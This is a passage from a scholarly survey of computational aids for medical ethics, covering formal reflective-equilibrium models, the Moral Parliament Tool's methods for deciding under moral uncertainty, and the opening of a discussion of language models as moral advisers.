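It is less clear who should decide what counts as a correction. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg answer that people would be held to their own standards, since most of us already agree that moral judgements should not depend on ignorance or prejudice. This works well for race but less well for drinking, which lowered a patient's score more than skin cancer did in the survey by Freedman and colleagues. One person might see this as prejudice against people with an addiction, and another as a fair judgement about responsibility. Most respondents in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's surveys thought that alcohol abuse should count, so a correction based on majority opinion would leave the penalty in place, and would give little protection to any group that most people look down on. If a hospital or a panel of ethicists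 removed the penalty instead, it would impose the kind of outside standard that the proposal is meant to avoid.

Correcting for ignorance also requires someone to choose which facts respondents see. The four interviewees who began to count waiting time at about five years had taken that threshold from a single statistic in the introduction. Another true statistic, perhaps about how long transplanted kidneys last, might have led them to care more about something else. Designers could reduce this influence by letting respondents ask for the facts they want, or by having people with opposing views agree on which facts to include.

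Confusion is the hardest of the three to identify. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it may look the same as a considered view that a feature matters more in some contexts than in others. The participant who counted extra years of life only for patients without dependents might have been simplifying a difficult task, or might have believed that a parent's claim does not depend on how long they will live. A program that corrected this pattern could override a moral conviction.

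A surgeon using a personal advisory program could settle many of these questions alone. The program would show the uncorrected and corrected predictions and the reason for the difference, and the surgeon could accept or reject the change. No single person can do this for a public policy, so its designers would need an accepted procedure for approving corrections. The proposal does not include one.

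### Predicting a patient's own choice

Patient preference predictors use similar statistics to estimate what a patient who can no longer decide would choose, rather than who ought to have priority. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 to survey many people about the treatment they would want in various situations, and then to infer an incapacitated patient's likely wishes from the answers of people of similar age, sex, religion and so on. For the 78-year-old man on dialysis, such a program might report that 70% of similar men would want to stop. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose instead to train a language model on information about the man himself, such as his own writing. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful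 or Unnecessary*, objects that if his messages reveal what he wanted, his family and doctors can read them, and if they don't, the program will fall back on what similar people want while its answer sounds specific to him. Supporters reply in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that relatives often guess wrongly too, and that the objections are reasons to design the programs carefully rather than abandon them. Even a perfect prediction would not complete the ethical judgement, because, as *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out, deciding as the patient would have decided also requires the moral claim that his choice should be followed. That claim is easier to defend than the claim that a kidney should go to whomever the public prefers, since the treatment is his and the decision mainly affects him.

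## Reflective equilibrium as a computer model

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would correct people's judgements for ignorance, confusion and bias, but someone has to decide what counts as an error. In reflective equilibrium, people look for errors by comparing their verdicts on cases with the general principles they find plausible. Where the two conflict, they change one or the other until their verdicts and principles fit together. Suppose a doctor believes that staff should always do as a patient asks, but also that they should give a life-saving injection to a man who refuses it only because he is terrified of needles. The doctor cannot keep both beliefs, but could give up the verdict about the injection or limit the principle to fully autonomous wishes.

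The philosopher Nelson Goodman first proposed this kind of mutual adjustment as a way to justify rules of inference. John Rawls named it and brought it into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls started from considered judgements, which people make when they are calm, reasonably well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls the method dominant in moral and political philosophy, and Beauchamp and Childress are among its supporters.

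In a narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that match their initial judgements, changing those judgements only slightly. In a wide one, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider all of these.

Philosophers had described reflective equilibrium loosely, without rules for choosing the principles or a clear definition of fit. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a procedure a computer can run.

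### Sentences, commitments and theories

The model needs a list of sentences on one topic, each with its negation, and a set of valid arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. These commitments can conflict indirectly, but they cannot include both a sentence and its negation. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, which serve as principles. Its content is everything that follows from those principles, including the principles themselves.

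The program alternates between two revisions. It first holds the commitments fixed and chooses the theory with the highest overall score, then holds the theory fixed and chooses the commitments with the highest overall score. It stops when neither revision changes anything. The score combines three quantities:

- Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments: *A* = 1 − (*a*/*N*)². *N* is the number of sentences, counting each sentence and its negation once. The penalty *a* goes up by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or does not imply, and by 0.3 for each implication on which the person has no view.
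- Systematicity rewards theories that derive a lot from few principles: *S* = 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)², where *p* is the number of principles and *c* is the number of sentences in the theory's content.
- Faithfulness measures how much of the starting point survives: *F* = 1 − (*f*/*N*)², where *f* is the number of starting commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. New commitments carry no penalty.

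With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues use in their examples, the overall score is

*Z* = 0.35*A* + 0.55*S* + 0.10*F*

Baumberger and Brun describe an equilibrium as a stable balance between a "conservative" pull from the starting commitments and a "progressive" pull from the goals of inquiry. In the formula, faithfulness provides the first pull and systematicity provides much of the second. Beisbart and colleagues report that other weights in the same region give identical results in their examples, but they do not argue that their weights are correct.

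### A doctor's five verdicts

Beisbart and colleagues tried the model on seven sentences with no subject matter. The medical meanings given here are invented to make one of their runs easier to follow. Two of the sentences are broad principles, "always do as the patient asks" and "always do what is most likely to keep the patient alive". The other five are verdicts on cases. At the start, a doctor accepts all five verdicts and has no view on either principle.

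| Verdict | "Do as the patient asks" | "Keep the patient alive" | Doctor's final view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a diagnosis from the family if the patient wants this | Implies it | No bearing | None |
| Accept a religious refusal of a life-saving transfusion | Implies it | Rules it out | Rejects it |
| Perform a life-saving operation that the patient wants | Implies it | Implies it | Accepts it |
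| Give a life-saving injection that the patient refuses only from fear of needles | Rules it out | Implies it | Accepts it |
| Treat an unconscious patient whose wishes nobody knows | No bearing | Implies it | Accepts it |

The program reaches these final views in four steps.

| Step | Revision | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopt a theory with two principles: "keep the patient alive" and the verdict about the diagnosis | 0.9705 |
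| 2 | Accept everything the theory implies, which reverses the verdict on the transfusion | 0.9867 |
| 3 | Drop the verdict about the diagnosis as a principle | 0.9908 |
| 4 | Drop it as a commitment as well | 0.9918 |

In step 1, the theory contradicts the doctor's verdict on the transfusion. It also implies that "keep the patient alive" is true and that "do as the patient asks" is false, and the doctor has no view on either. The penalty is 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6, so *A* = 1 − (1.6/7)² = 0.9478. With two principles and seven sentences in its content, the theory has *S* = 1 − (1/7)² = 0.9796. The doctor has not changed any views yet, so *F* = 1. The combined score is 0.9705, compared with 0.9517 for "keep the patient alive" alone.

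The second principle is worth including in step 1 but not in step 3 because the formula squares the penalties. One more mismatch therefore adds a large penalty when the theory already fits badly, but a very small one when everything else fits. In step 4, no principle supports the verdict about the diagnosis, and dropping that verdict improves account slightly more than it reduces faithfulness.

The doctor began with five verdicts that many clinicians would share and ended up willing to force a transfusion on a competent adult. This happened largely because neither of the two broad principles in the list of sentences fits all five verdicts. If the list also contained "follow a fully autonomous wish, and otherwise keep the patient alive", which implies all five, the doctor could keep every verdict and reach a perfect score of 1. But the program cannot write new sentences, so whoever draws up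 the list determines which compromises the doctor can find.

### Fixed points and ties

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always reaches a fixed point, where neither revision changes anything. The program makes a change only if it raises the score, so it never returns to an earlier combination of theory and commitments. Since there are only finitely many combinations, it must eventually stop. They describe the rising score as epistemic progress, but the proof would also hold for a badly chosen score.

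A fixed point may not have the highest possible score, because each revision changes only the theory or only the commitments. In 500 runs from random starting commitments, 95% of the fixed points had the highest possible score. In 75% of those, the theory implied all the commitments and nothing else, which Beisbart and colleagues call a full equilibrium. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

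The model can also produce more than one result. In step 1 of the doctor's case, a theory made up of "do as the patient asks" and the verdict about the unconscious patient scores the same as the one the program adopted, and the program chooses between them at random. If it had chosen the other theory, the doctor would end up accepting the refusal of the transfusion, rejecting the injection and having no view on the unconscious patient. The same doctor with the same starting views could get opposite advice about two of the five patients. An adviser based on the model would have to show both results, since either one alone would look more settled than it is.

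### Agreement between people

Critics of reflective equilibrium have long objected that people who start with different views will end with different views, each apparently justified. Later simulations with the same model tested this on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, with two random starting points for each. They used weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. About half of the starting points led to at least one full equilibrium. Among the pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, only 27% reached the same one.

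Among the pairs in which both starting points led to a full equilibrium, 7% were compatible at the start and 31% at equilibrium. Two sets of commitments are compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. Part of this increase came from each simulated person removing their own contradictions, because a set that contradicts itself is incompatible with every other set. Compared sentence by sentence, the two sets of views became only slightly more similar.

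A further test used every possible starting point in 30 sets of arguments. Typically, several hundred starting points led to only about 22 full equilibria, so the model narrows the options considerably. Yet in all 30 sets, every sentence appeared in an equilibrium reached from some starting point, and its negation appeared in one reached from another.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model and found even less agreement. In their model, ten simulated people consider cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. A person's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance for how far other cases may differ from the central one. Some cases come with an intuition that the person should accept or reject them. If an intuition conflicts with the rule, the person can ignore the intuition, postpone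 the case, change the tolerance or change the central case.

These choices can lead people to different rules even if they have agreed about everything so far. Suppose two people have the central case YYYN and a tolerance of one feature in four, and both have the intuition that they should accept NYYY, which differs from YYYN in two features. One moves the central case to NYYN and the other to YYYY. Both rules now cover NYYY, but they give different results for some later cases.

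Everyone in this model eventually reaches their own equilibrium. When the ten people started with different rules, they usually ended up with close to ten different equilibria. Even when they started with the same rule, they tended to drift apart, especially if they had more intuitions, because each conflict was another chance to choose differently. They converged well only if they also shared their ways of handling conflicts, their ranking of the features, the number of their intuitions and the order of the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people would share so much.

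Baumgaertner and Lassiter advise against comparing the two models directly. In theirs, people never reconsider a case they have classified, whereas Beisbart and colleagues' program can revise any commitment at any time. The people in both models also work alone, unlike the members of an ethics committee. Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect that people would converge faster if they told one another about their rules and verdicts, but neither model can test this yet.

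### Weights, size and practical use

The most thorough check of Beisbart and colleagues' model is Freivogel and Cacean's *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024), which compares the original with three variants over a wide range of settings. They found that the model's behaviour depends crucially on the setup, including the weights and the number of sentences, and they drew no general conclusion about how well any version performs. Most results were free of contradictions, but only a fairly small share were full equilibria.

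They also identified a weakness in the measure of systematicity. A theory with a single principle always scores 1, because *p* − 1 is 0, regardless of how much follows from the principle. "Keep the patient alive" therefore gets the same score as "keep this patient's diagnosis from the family", although the first applies to every patient in the hospital and the second to only one.

The number of sentences is a more practical obstacle. Freivogel and Cacean used lists of 12 to 18 sentences and see no solid basis for extending their findings to longer ones. A reconstruction of one well-known philosophy article, on whether a bystander may divert a runaway trolley, needed 25 sentences. A person can accept, reject or have no view on each sentence, so there are 3²⁵, or roughly 850 billion, possible sets of commitments to compare at every revision. Variants that change one sentence at a time need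 far less computing, but they fail to reach the best score more often as the list grows.

To use the model for the 78-year-old man on dialysis, the intensive-care team would have to list the relevant principles and verdicts, work out which follow from which, and choose the three weights. They would do much of the ethical thinking before running the program. This preparation might reveal a conflict that nobody had noticed, but a careful discussion could do the same.

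The model is a tool for studying the method of reflective equilibrium, and Beisbart and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. Nobody has shown that the model improves its users' judgements, and the simulations could not test this because they involved no users. A 2026 adviser made up of several language-model agents also draws on reflective equilibrium, but it works through conversation and is discussed later with the other language models.

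### Coherent prejudice

Suppose a doctor thinks that each of five patients who drink heavily should wait longer for treatment. The principle "people who drink heavily deserve less care" implies all five verdicts. If the doctor also accepts the principle and everything else that follows from it, account, systematicity and faithfulness all equal 1. The formula then gives a perfect score and the program changes nothing, whether or not the principle is true.

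This is a version of an old objection to reflective equilibrium, which *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium* (Ellis and McBrayer, 2019) calls "Garbage-In, Garbage-Out". If the starting judgements come from prejudice or unexamined dogma, making them coherent may only make the prejudice more consistent. A related complaint is that the method is too conservative, giving people too little reason to change their initial views.

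Beisbart and colleagues reply that how conservative the method is depends on the weights. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, tested this by comparing the model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One reduces the starting commitments to a minimal set of principles and accepts exactly what follows from them. The other keeps the starting commitments, dropping one at random if they are inconsistent. Across 11,250 setups, the model did better than these procedures only with certain weights, generally those that favoured account and systematicity. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is not too conservative. But one of the tests measured how far the commitments moved from the starting point, and a prejudiced person can move a long way towards a simpler and more sweeping prejudice.

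Rawls's restriction to considered judgements gives some protection, since it excludes what people think when they are upset or stand to gain. However, a person can be calm, well informed and disinterested and still be badly wrong. Rawls also suggested discarding judgements in which people have little confidence, which can make matters worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right views who is slightly drawn to equality. Discarding this person's hesitant judgements would remove the ones that might have led them to change.

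Wide reflective equilibrium is a better reply. The doctor would also have to consider medical evidence about addiction and theories of when people are responsible for their illnesses, and these might undermine the principle about drinkers. This works only if the background theories have support of their own, so the philosopher Norman Daniels required them to rest at least partly on judgements other than the ones that support the principle. Under this rule, the doctor could not defend the principle with a theory of responsibility whose only support was the conviction that heavy drinkers deserve less care.

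Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, add that some commitments have credibility that doesn't depend on how well they fit with the rest. Theories about intuition, memory and other sources of belief would indicate when to trust a commitment. A surgeon's verdict reached at 3 a.m. without reading the charts might then count for less than one reached after a night's sleep. Beisbart and Brun think these theories must also be justified through reflective equilibrium, so the whole network of beliefs has to support itself.

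These replies show that the method can lead someone to revise a prejudice, though they don't guarantee that it will remove one. If a person's background theories are also prejudiced, the conflict that should prompt a revision may never arise. The 2021 model includes only part of this defence. Its arguments can incorporate background theories, and a programmer could add fixed sentences that the commitments must not contradict, but it treats all commitments as equally credible. Beisbart and colleagues say that they left out weights for commitments to keep the model simple and that the weights would be easy to add.

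### Linking moral psychology and machine ethics

The model represents one person's views, but in *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues want to apply the same idea to whole populations. The group includes Anderson and Anderson, who built GenEth, and several of the kidney researchers. They think moral psychology and machine ethics could help each other if both fields expressed their theories as algorithms, with computational reflective equilibrium linking the two.

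In their version, the principles are pieces of logic, mathematics or code, and the intuitions are statistics from representative samples of experts and the public. Researchers alternate between two stages. In the "formalize" stage, they express moral principles and findings about human judgement in a form that a computer can use. In the "evaluate" stage, they run the result on test cases and compare its output with people's judgements and the requirements of ethical theory. If a principle and an intuition conflict, they revise the principle or give up the intuition.

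They illustrate this with kidney exchange. Suppose researchers write an algorithm that gives priority to patients in better general health, which seems reasonable at first. When they test it on patient data, they find that it disadvantages poorer patients, because poverty tends to bring additional illnesses. They change the algorithm to reduce this bias. From people's objections to the first version, they also learn that human judgement includes a concern for fairness that nobody had stated. They then test this new principle in the same way.

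This example also answers part of the objection about prejudice, because the evidence of the problem comes from outside the original judgements. If most people had never thought about the link between poverty and general health, statistics about their opinions could not have revealed the problem.

Awad and colleagues describe a research programme, not a finished procedure. They provide no counterpart to the weights in Beisbart and colleagues' formula, so whether to revise a principle or an intuition when they conflict is left to collective reflection and scientific cooperation. This gap matters most where experts and the public disagree. A German commission on driverless cars ruled out using victims' ages to decide whom to spare, while surveys found that the public would typically spare the young over the old. An algorithm could fit either view perfectly. Awad and colleagues suggest informing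 the public, predicting what people would think under better conditions, or using democratic decision-making, and they regard who should decide as an open question.

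## The Moral Parliament Tool: choosing under uncertainty between moral theories

People who have carefully fitted their principles and judgements together may still find more than one moral theory plausible. A doctor could know everything about the condition of the 78-year-old man on dialysis and still be unsure whether prolonging his life is good in itself or only if he can enjoy it. Moral uncertainty is this uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, rather than about the facts.

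The standard way to handle uncertainty about facts in decision theory is to choose the option with the highest expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a doctor who can treat a minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. If a partial cure is worth 90, a full cure 100 and death −100, drug A has an expected value of 90, while B and C each have an expected value of 0. The doctor should prescribe A, even though it is certainly not the best drug. MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, argue for treating uncertainty about moral theories in much the same way where possible. If they are right, the best choice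 may be one that no theory ranks first.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities built the Moral Parliament Tool to let people try this approach and its rivals. The original version helps donors divide money among 19 invented charitable projects, and a later one covers public health.

### Worldviews, projects and seats

The tool represents each moral outlook, or worldview, as a list of weights, usually between 0 and 1, for the things a person might value. In the public-health version, the weights cover six dimensions: how well off the beneficiaries are, whether they live now or in the future, their age, whether a project saves lives or improves them, whether it promotes autonomy or general well-being, and whether it works by small steps or by changing whole systems. Users can pick a ready-made worldview or set their own weights.

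Each project has a matching list showing what share of its benefits falls into each category. It also has a scale, the total good it would do as judged by someone who fully valued all its effects. Experts are meant to supply these figures, so users only have to say what they value. In the kidney surveys, by contrast, people judged patients directly, and their answers mixed moral views with guesses about medicine.

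A worldview called Rule of Rescue, which favours people in immediate danger, gives a weight of 1 to saving lives and 0.1 to improving them. A project that supplies hospitals with antiviral drugs for severe COVID-19 gets 90% of its benefit from saving lives and 10% from improving them, so it scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 on this dimension. The tool repeats this for the other five dimensions, multiplies the six results to get about 0.31, and multiplies that by the project's scale. Because the tool multiplies the results, a low result on one dimension can make a project's overall score low. Rule of Rescue gives no weight to future people, so it gives almost nothing to vaccine research, which mostly benefits them.

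Each worldview then gets seats in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the user's confidence in it. Someone equally confident in two worldviews could give each ten delegates. A group can use the same parliament to represent disagreement between its members, with the seats showing how many people hold each view. Finally, the user chooses one of the tool's eight conflict rules, which are methods for turning the delegates' scores into a decision.

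### How the methods can disagree

In an invented example, a hospital manager has a grant to spend on an extra intensive-care bed (X), home visits by nurses (Y) or hospice care (Z). The manager is unsure which of three moral theories is correct.

| Theory | Confidence | X: intensive care | Y: home visits | Z: hospice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolong life | 0.40 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Relieve suffering | 0.35 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
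| Help patients live as they choose | 0.25 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Following the favourite theory means doing what the theory one is most confident in recommends. Here that theory is "prolong life", in which the manager has 40% confidence, so the manager buys the bed. The manager would make the same choice with 99% confidence in it. The other two theories, which together have the remaining 60% of the manager's confidence, both rank the bed last.

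Maximising expected choiceworthiness means multiplying each theory's score for an option by the confidence in that theory, adding up the results and choosing the option with the highest total. Home visits get 0.4 × 6 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.25 × 5 = 5.75, hospice care gets 5.5 and the bed gets 4, so home visits are chosen even though no theory ranks them first.

Maximin judges each option by the lowest score that any theory gives it, then picks the option whose lowest score is highest. The bed and the hospice each get a 0 from at least one theory, while home visits never score below 5, so home visits win again. Maximin doesn't weight theories by the manager's confidence in them, so even a theory the manager barely believes can rule out an option.

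Borda voting uses only each theory's ranking of the options. In the tool's version, an option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The method weights these scores by confidence in each theory and adds them up. Hospice care wins, with −2 from the first theory and +2 from each of the other two, for a weighted total of −0.8 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.4. Home visits come second in every ranking and score 0, and the bed scores −0.4.

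Nash bargaining requires something divisible, such as money. Each theory controls a share of the grant equal to its share of the seats. Without an agreement, each share goes to the option its theory ranks highest, so 40% goes to intensive care and 60% to the hospice. The tool also offers this split as a separate method, called the Moral Marketplace. If every pound does as much good as the last, the split scores 4, 6 and 4.8 under the three theories, each using its own scale. Among the allocations that score higher than this split under every theory, the method chooses the one with the largest product of gains. If each theory's gain is counted once, the result is about 79% for home visits and 21% for the hospice, which scores 4.7, 6.9 and 5.6.

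If the manager triples every score from the first theory, that theory's ranking of the options and the ratios between their scores stay the same. But the bed now has the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 12, compared with 10.55 for home visits and 5.5 for hospice care. Any multiplier above about 2.1 puts the bed first, while reducing the first theory's scores by 11% puts hospice care first. The outcome therefore depends on how large a point on one theory's scale is compared with a point on another's, and nothing in either theory determines that.

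### A budget for COVID-19

Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, apply the tool to a local government with a grant to fight COVID-19. Six hypothetical participants, each with a different worldview, have one seat each. The Social Engineer wants to transform health systems for future generations, Capabilities wants everyone to have the freedom and resources to flourish, and Redress wants to make up for past injustice. The Utilitarian, the Libertarian and Rule of Rescue hold the other seats. The published weights give these scores:

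| Worldview | Air filters in schools | Mask mandates | Antivirals | Vaccine research | Vaccine outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Engineer | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Rule of Rescue | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Capabilities | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Utilitarian | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Libertarian | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Redress | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
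| Average | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The recommended budget depends on the method and on whether extra money for a project does less and less good. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* assumes that it does in a second run of the same example. In approval voting, which the table includes, delegates vote for every allocation that gives them at least a set share (80% by default) of what their ideal allocation would give them.

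| Method | Constant returns | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Everything to vaccine research | A slight majority to the two vaccine projects |
| Maximin | A very even split | More to antivirals |
| Approval voting | Only the two vaccine projects | Most to the vaccine projects, some to the others |
| Borda voting | Vaccine outreach | Vaccine outreach |
| Moral Marketplace | Four projects, nothing for mask mandates | Some money for mask mandates too |

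Following the favourite theory, the one with the most seats, gives no result because all six worldviews have the same number. Vaccine outreach wins the Borda vote because no worldview ranks it below third. With constant returns, only half of the delegates approve of the budget that wins under approval voting, although the method sounds like a search for consensus.

Clatterbuck and colleagues reused the six worldviews for budgets on maternal health and global health without asking participants new questions. This is an advantage over surveys that must be repeated for each decision, but it relies on people accepting what their general values imply. Someone might, for example, give children extra weight in medicine but not in other areas of life. Experts may also disagree about the shares, since "worse off" could mean poorer, sicker or historically mistreated.

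The example sets aside disagreement about facts by giving all five projects the same scale, an assumption Clatterbuck and colleagues call unrealistic. Such disagreement can change which project is favoured. In the charity version, when Rethink Priorities multiplied one project's scale by ten, that project went from performing poorly to being the favourite under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, though not under approval voting.

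### Theories without a common scale

Critics of expected choiceworthiness object that moral theories have no common unit for comparing their scores. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to the tool's methods, accepts that without a common scale the resulting recommendations may be an artefact of the numbers used.

This seems to have happened in the COVID-19 example. Clatterbuck and colleagues attribute vaccine research's win to strong support from the Social Engineer and the Utilitarian. But the Utilitarian gives full weight to nearly every kind of benefit, so its scores range from 0.25 to 0.67, while those of Redress range only from 0.05 to 0.10. Although each has one seat, the Utilitarian influences the average far more. Rescaling each worldview's scores so that its favourite project gets 1 puts vaccine outreach ahead of vaccine research, with an average of 0.63 against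 0.56. A supporter of Redress has no reason to accept that past injustice matters so little just because their worldview gives low weights to other things.

The problem is worse when a theory assigns extreme scores. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) describes a robot with a deontological theory that gives one action a score of −1,000 because people might die. Even 1% confidence in that theory would take 10 points off the action's expected score, enough to rule out any option in the hospital example. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a theory that the user thinks is almost certainly false can determine the decision.

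It is hard to include absolute moral rules without risking this. Clatterbuck and colleagues admit that their tool may misrepresent deontological views that contain them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes expressing such a rule in numbers by capping the value of saving lives at 100, however many are saved, and assigning −1,000 to killing an innocent person. This works within a single theory, but in a parliament that maximises expected choiceworthiness, the −1,000 would give the theory far more power than its share of the seats.

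One of several replies, from Tarsney's *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), is that the content of the theories, including the claims that justify their values, should determine how to compare them. This approach is most promising for closely related theories. For example, two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals matter can use a human headache as their common unit. It is much less clear what unit a utilitarian and a believer in absolute rights could share.

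Another reply is to give the theories a common scale by convention. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses variance voting, which rescales each theory's scores so that they are equally spread out, then weights them by confidence in the theory. In the hospital example, variance voting narrowly chooses home visits, and tripling the first theory's scores doesn't change the result. The drawback is that a theory on which the choice hardly matters gets as much influence as an equally trusted theory on which it is a matter of life and death.

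Borda voting avoids the problem of comparing scores across theories by ignoring their size, but this discards useful information. It would still choose hospice care if that option scored −500 under "prolong life". Nash bargaining keeps some of that information. It multiplies the theories' gains, so tripling one theory's scores triples the product for every possible agreement, and the same agreement still wins. Rethink Priorities nevertheless says that multiplying gains from different theories raises the comparison problem. Maximin is more vulnerable to it. Adding 10 points to every score from the second and third theories leaves each theory's ranking and the gaps between its scores unchanged, but makes maximin choose the intensive-care bed.

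### Stating one's confidence

The tool also requires users to state their confidence in each worldview as a number. In the hospital example, moving three percentage points of confidence from the first theory to the second changes the favourite theory, and it changes the choice under expected choiceworthiness from home visits to hospice care. Few people could say whether their confidence that life is good in itself is 40% or 37%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even for ordinary facts, people may be unable to judge their degrees of belief precisely enough by introspection.

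Designers of autonomous systems have often avoided the question. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) assumes a fixed confidence in each moral theory, taken from the designer's beliefs or a survey of the people concerned. *Accounting for Context* (2026) instead varies the confidence given to deontology and utilitarianism with the circumstances of the decision. This could produce more sensible behaviour, but the numbers no longer represent how likely each theory is to be true, since an emergency does not make utilitarianism more likely to be true.

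A user who cannot say exactly how confident they are in each theory can try a range of seat allocations and see whether the recommendation changes. If home visits win under every plausible allocation, the exact allocation does not matter. If the winner changes, the user at least learns that the choice is close.

Many people would struggle even to name the theories they find plausible. Seakgwa (2024), in *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users' Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, tried to work out people's theories from their answers to simpler questions. The results were to go into Genet, a model for machines that follow the user's own moral theory (unrelated to GenEth). Seakgwa built three prototypes, each of which classified people as utilitarians, deontologists, egoists or believers in divine command, the view that God's commands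 determine what is right:

- The first asked 34 questions from existing psychological questionnaires.
- The second asked people to rate 31 short scenarios about values such as care, fairness and loyalty, then inferred a theory from the ratings.
- The third presented thought experiments and asked which of four moral principles people would apply.

Forty people tried a prototype, but only 20 completed the study, 17 of them computer science students. Of the 20, three had used the first prototype, nine the second and eight the third. Seakgwa then checked each classification against how far people agreed with plain statements of the four theories and how they judged new dilemmas. The prototypes were about equally easy to use and equally inaccurate. The second prototype classified one person as a deontologist, but that person rated their agreement with deontology 2 out of 5 and with divine command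 5 out of 5, and answered every relevant dilemma as a believer in divine command would. The prototypes did better with two moral philosophers, classifying both as utilitarians. One described their own view as something like rule utilitarianism, and the other as a mixture of utilitarianism, virtue ethics and the ethics of care.

Seakgwa suggests that most people may not have a single preferred theory. That may well be true, but this study is weak evidence for it. With three to nine people per prototype, the study could reliably detect only correlations as strong as about 0.9, and programming errors lost some answers. The study also doesn't show that the prototypes were equally accurate, because a sample this small could reveal only very large differences between them.

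If people do lack a single theory, a parliament should represent them better than a label would, because it can give seats to several views. Someone still has to find out how many seats each view should get. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider letting people choose from a list of theories, set their own weights or talk to a language model that matches them to a worldview. They also consider inferring the weights from pairwise comparisons, as the kidney researchers did. They are unsure which would work best. They cite a study of food donation in which models trained on people's choices predicted new choices better than the rules people wrote for themselves, and participants preferred the trained models. But they expect comparisons that reveal a person's general outlook to be much harder to design.

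### Choosing a method

A user who is unsure about moral theories will probably also be unsure whether to follow the favourite theory, maximise expected choiceworthiness or hold a vote. Uncertainty about the method can matter as much as uncertainty about the theories. Rethink Priorities modelled a parliament on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, who belong to a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and gave about two thirds of the seats to various utilitarians. In this parliament, following the favourite theory sent the money to preventing global catastrophes, ranked-choice voting sent it to shrimp welfare, and the Moral Marketplace spread it across many causes.

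The user could assign a level of confidence to each method and combine the methods' recommendations, but this would require another method for combining them, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues offer a way to limit this regress. They argue that the right rule depends on the content of the theories. If scores are comparable across theories, the user should maximise expected choiceworthiness. If each theory has meaningful distances between options but shares no common unit with the others, the user can use variance voting. If the theories provide only rankings, the user can use Borda voting. This leaves the user less to choose, but people can still disagree about whether two theories are comparable, and someone who prefers to follow their favourite theory would reject the whole scheme.

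Rethink Priorities suggests trying out the methods and looking for a reflective equilibrium that covers them too. For groups, Clatterbuck and colleagues propose asking participants which methods seem fairest and having them rank the resulting budgets without knowing which method produced each one. This could show which method people would accept, and that matters to a government spending public money, but it is less help to a single doctor who wants to know what is right. A doctor deciding about the man on dialysis also has fewer methods to choose from, because bargaining works by dividing a budget, and the parliament cannot give 40% of its support to keeping him alive and 60% to letting him die.

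## Language models as moral advisers and their effect on users

A doctor can describe a patient to a chatbot in ordinary words and ask what to do, without scoring the case, stating a precise confidence in a moral theory, or allocating seats in a moral parliament. The answer also comes in ordinary words, usually with reasons. This makes language models much easier to use than the other advisers, but their answers are harder to trace because a language model has no clause or labelled weight that represents respect for autonomy.

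### How a model comes to give moral answers

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, as a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The text includes court judgments, advice columns, ethics textbooks and arguments on internet forums, so a model that predicts it well can also complete a sentence about a doctor who ignores a competent patient's refusal. Meier thinks that answers produced this way may come to reflect majority opinion on many ethical issues, but that moral reasons and deliberation do not cause them.

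Developers then ask people to compare several answers to the same question, and train the model to make the kind they prefer more likely. Raters usually follow the company's written guidelines, so both the company's views and their own affect the result. They may also prefer an answer because it is tactful or well organised, even if the advice isn't good.

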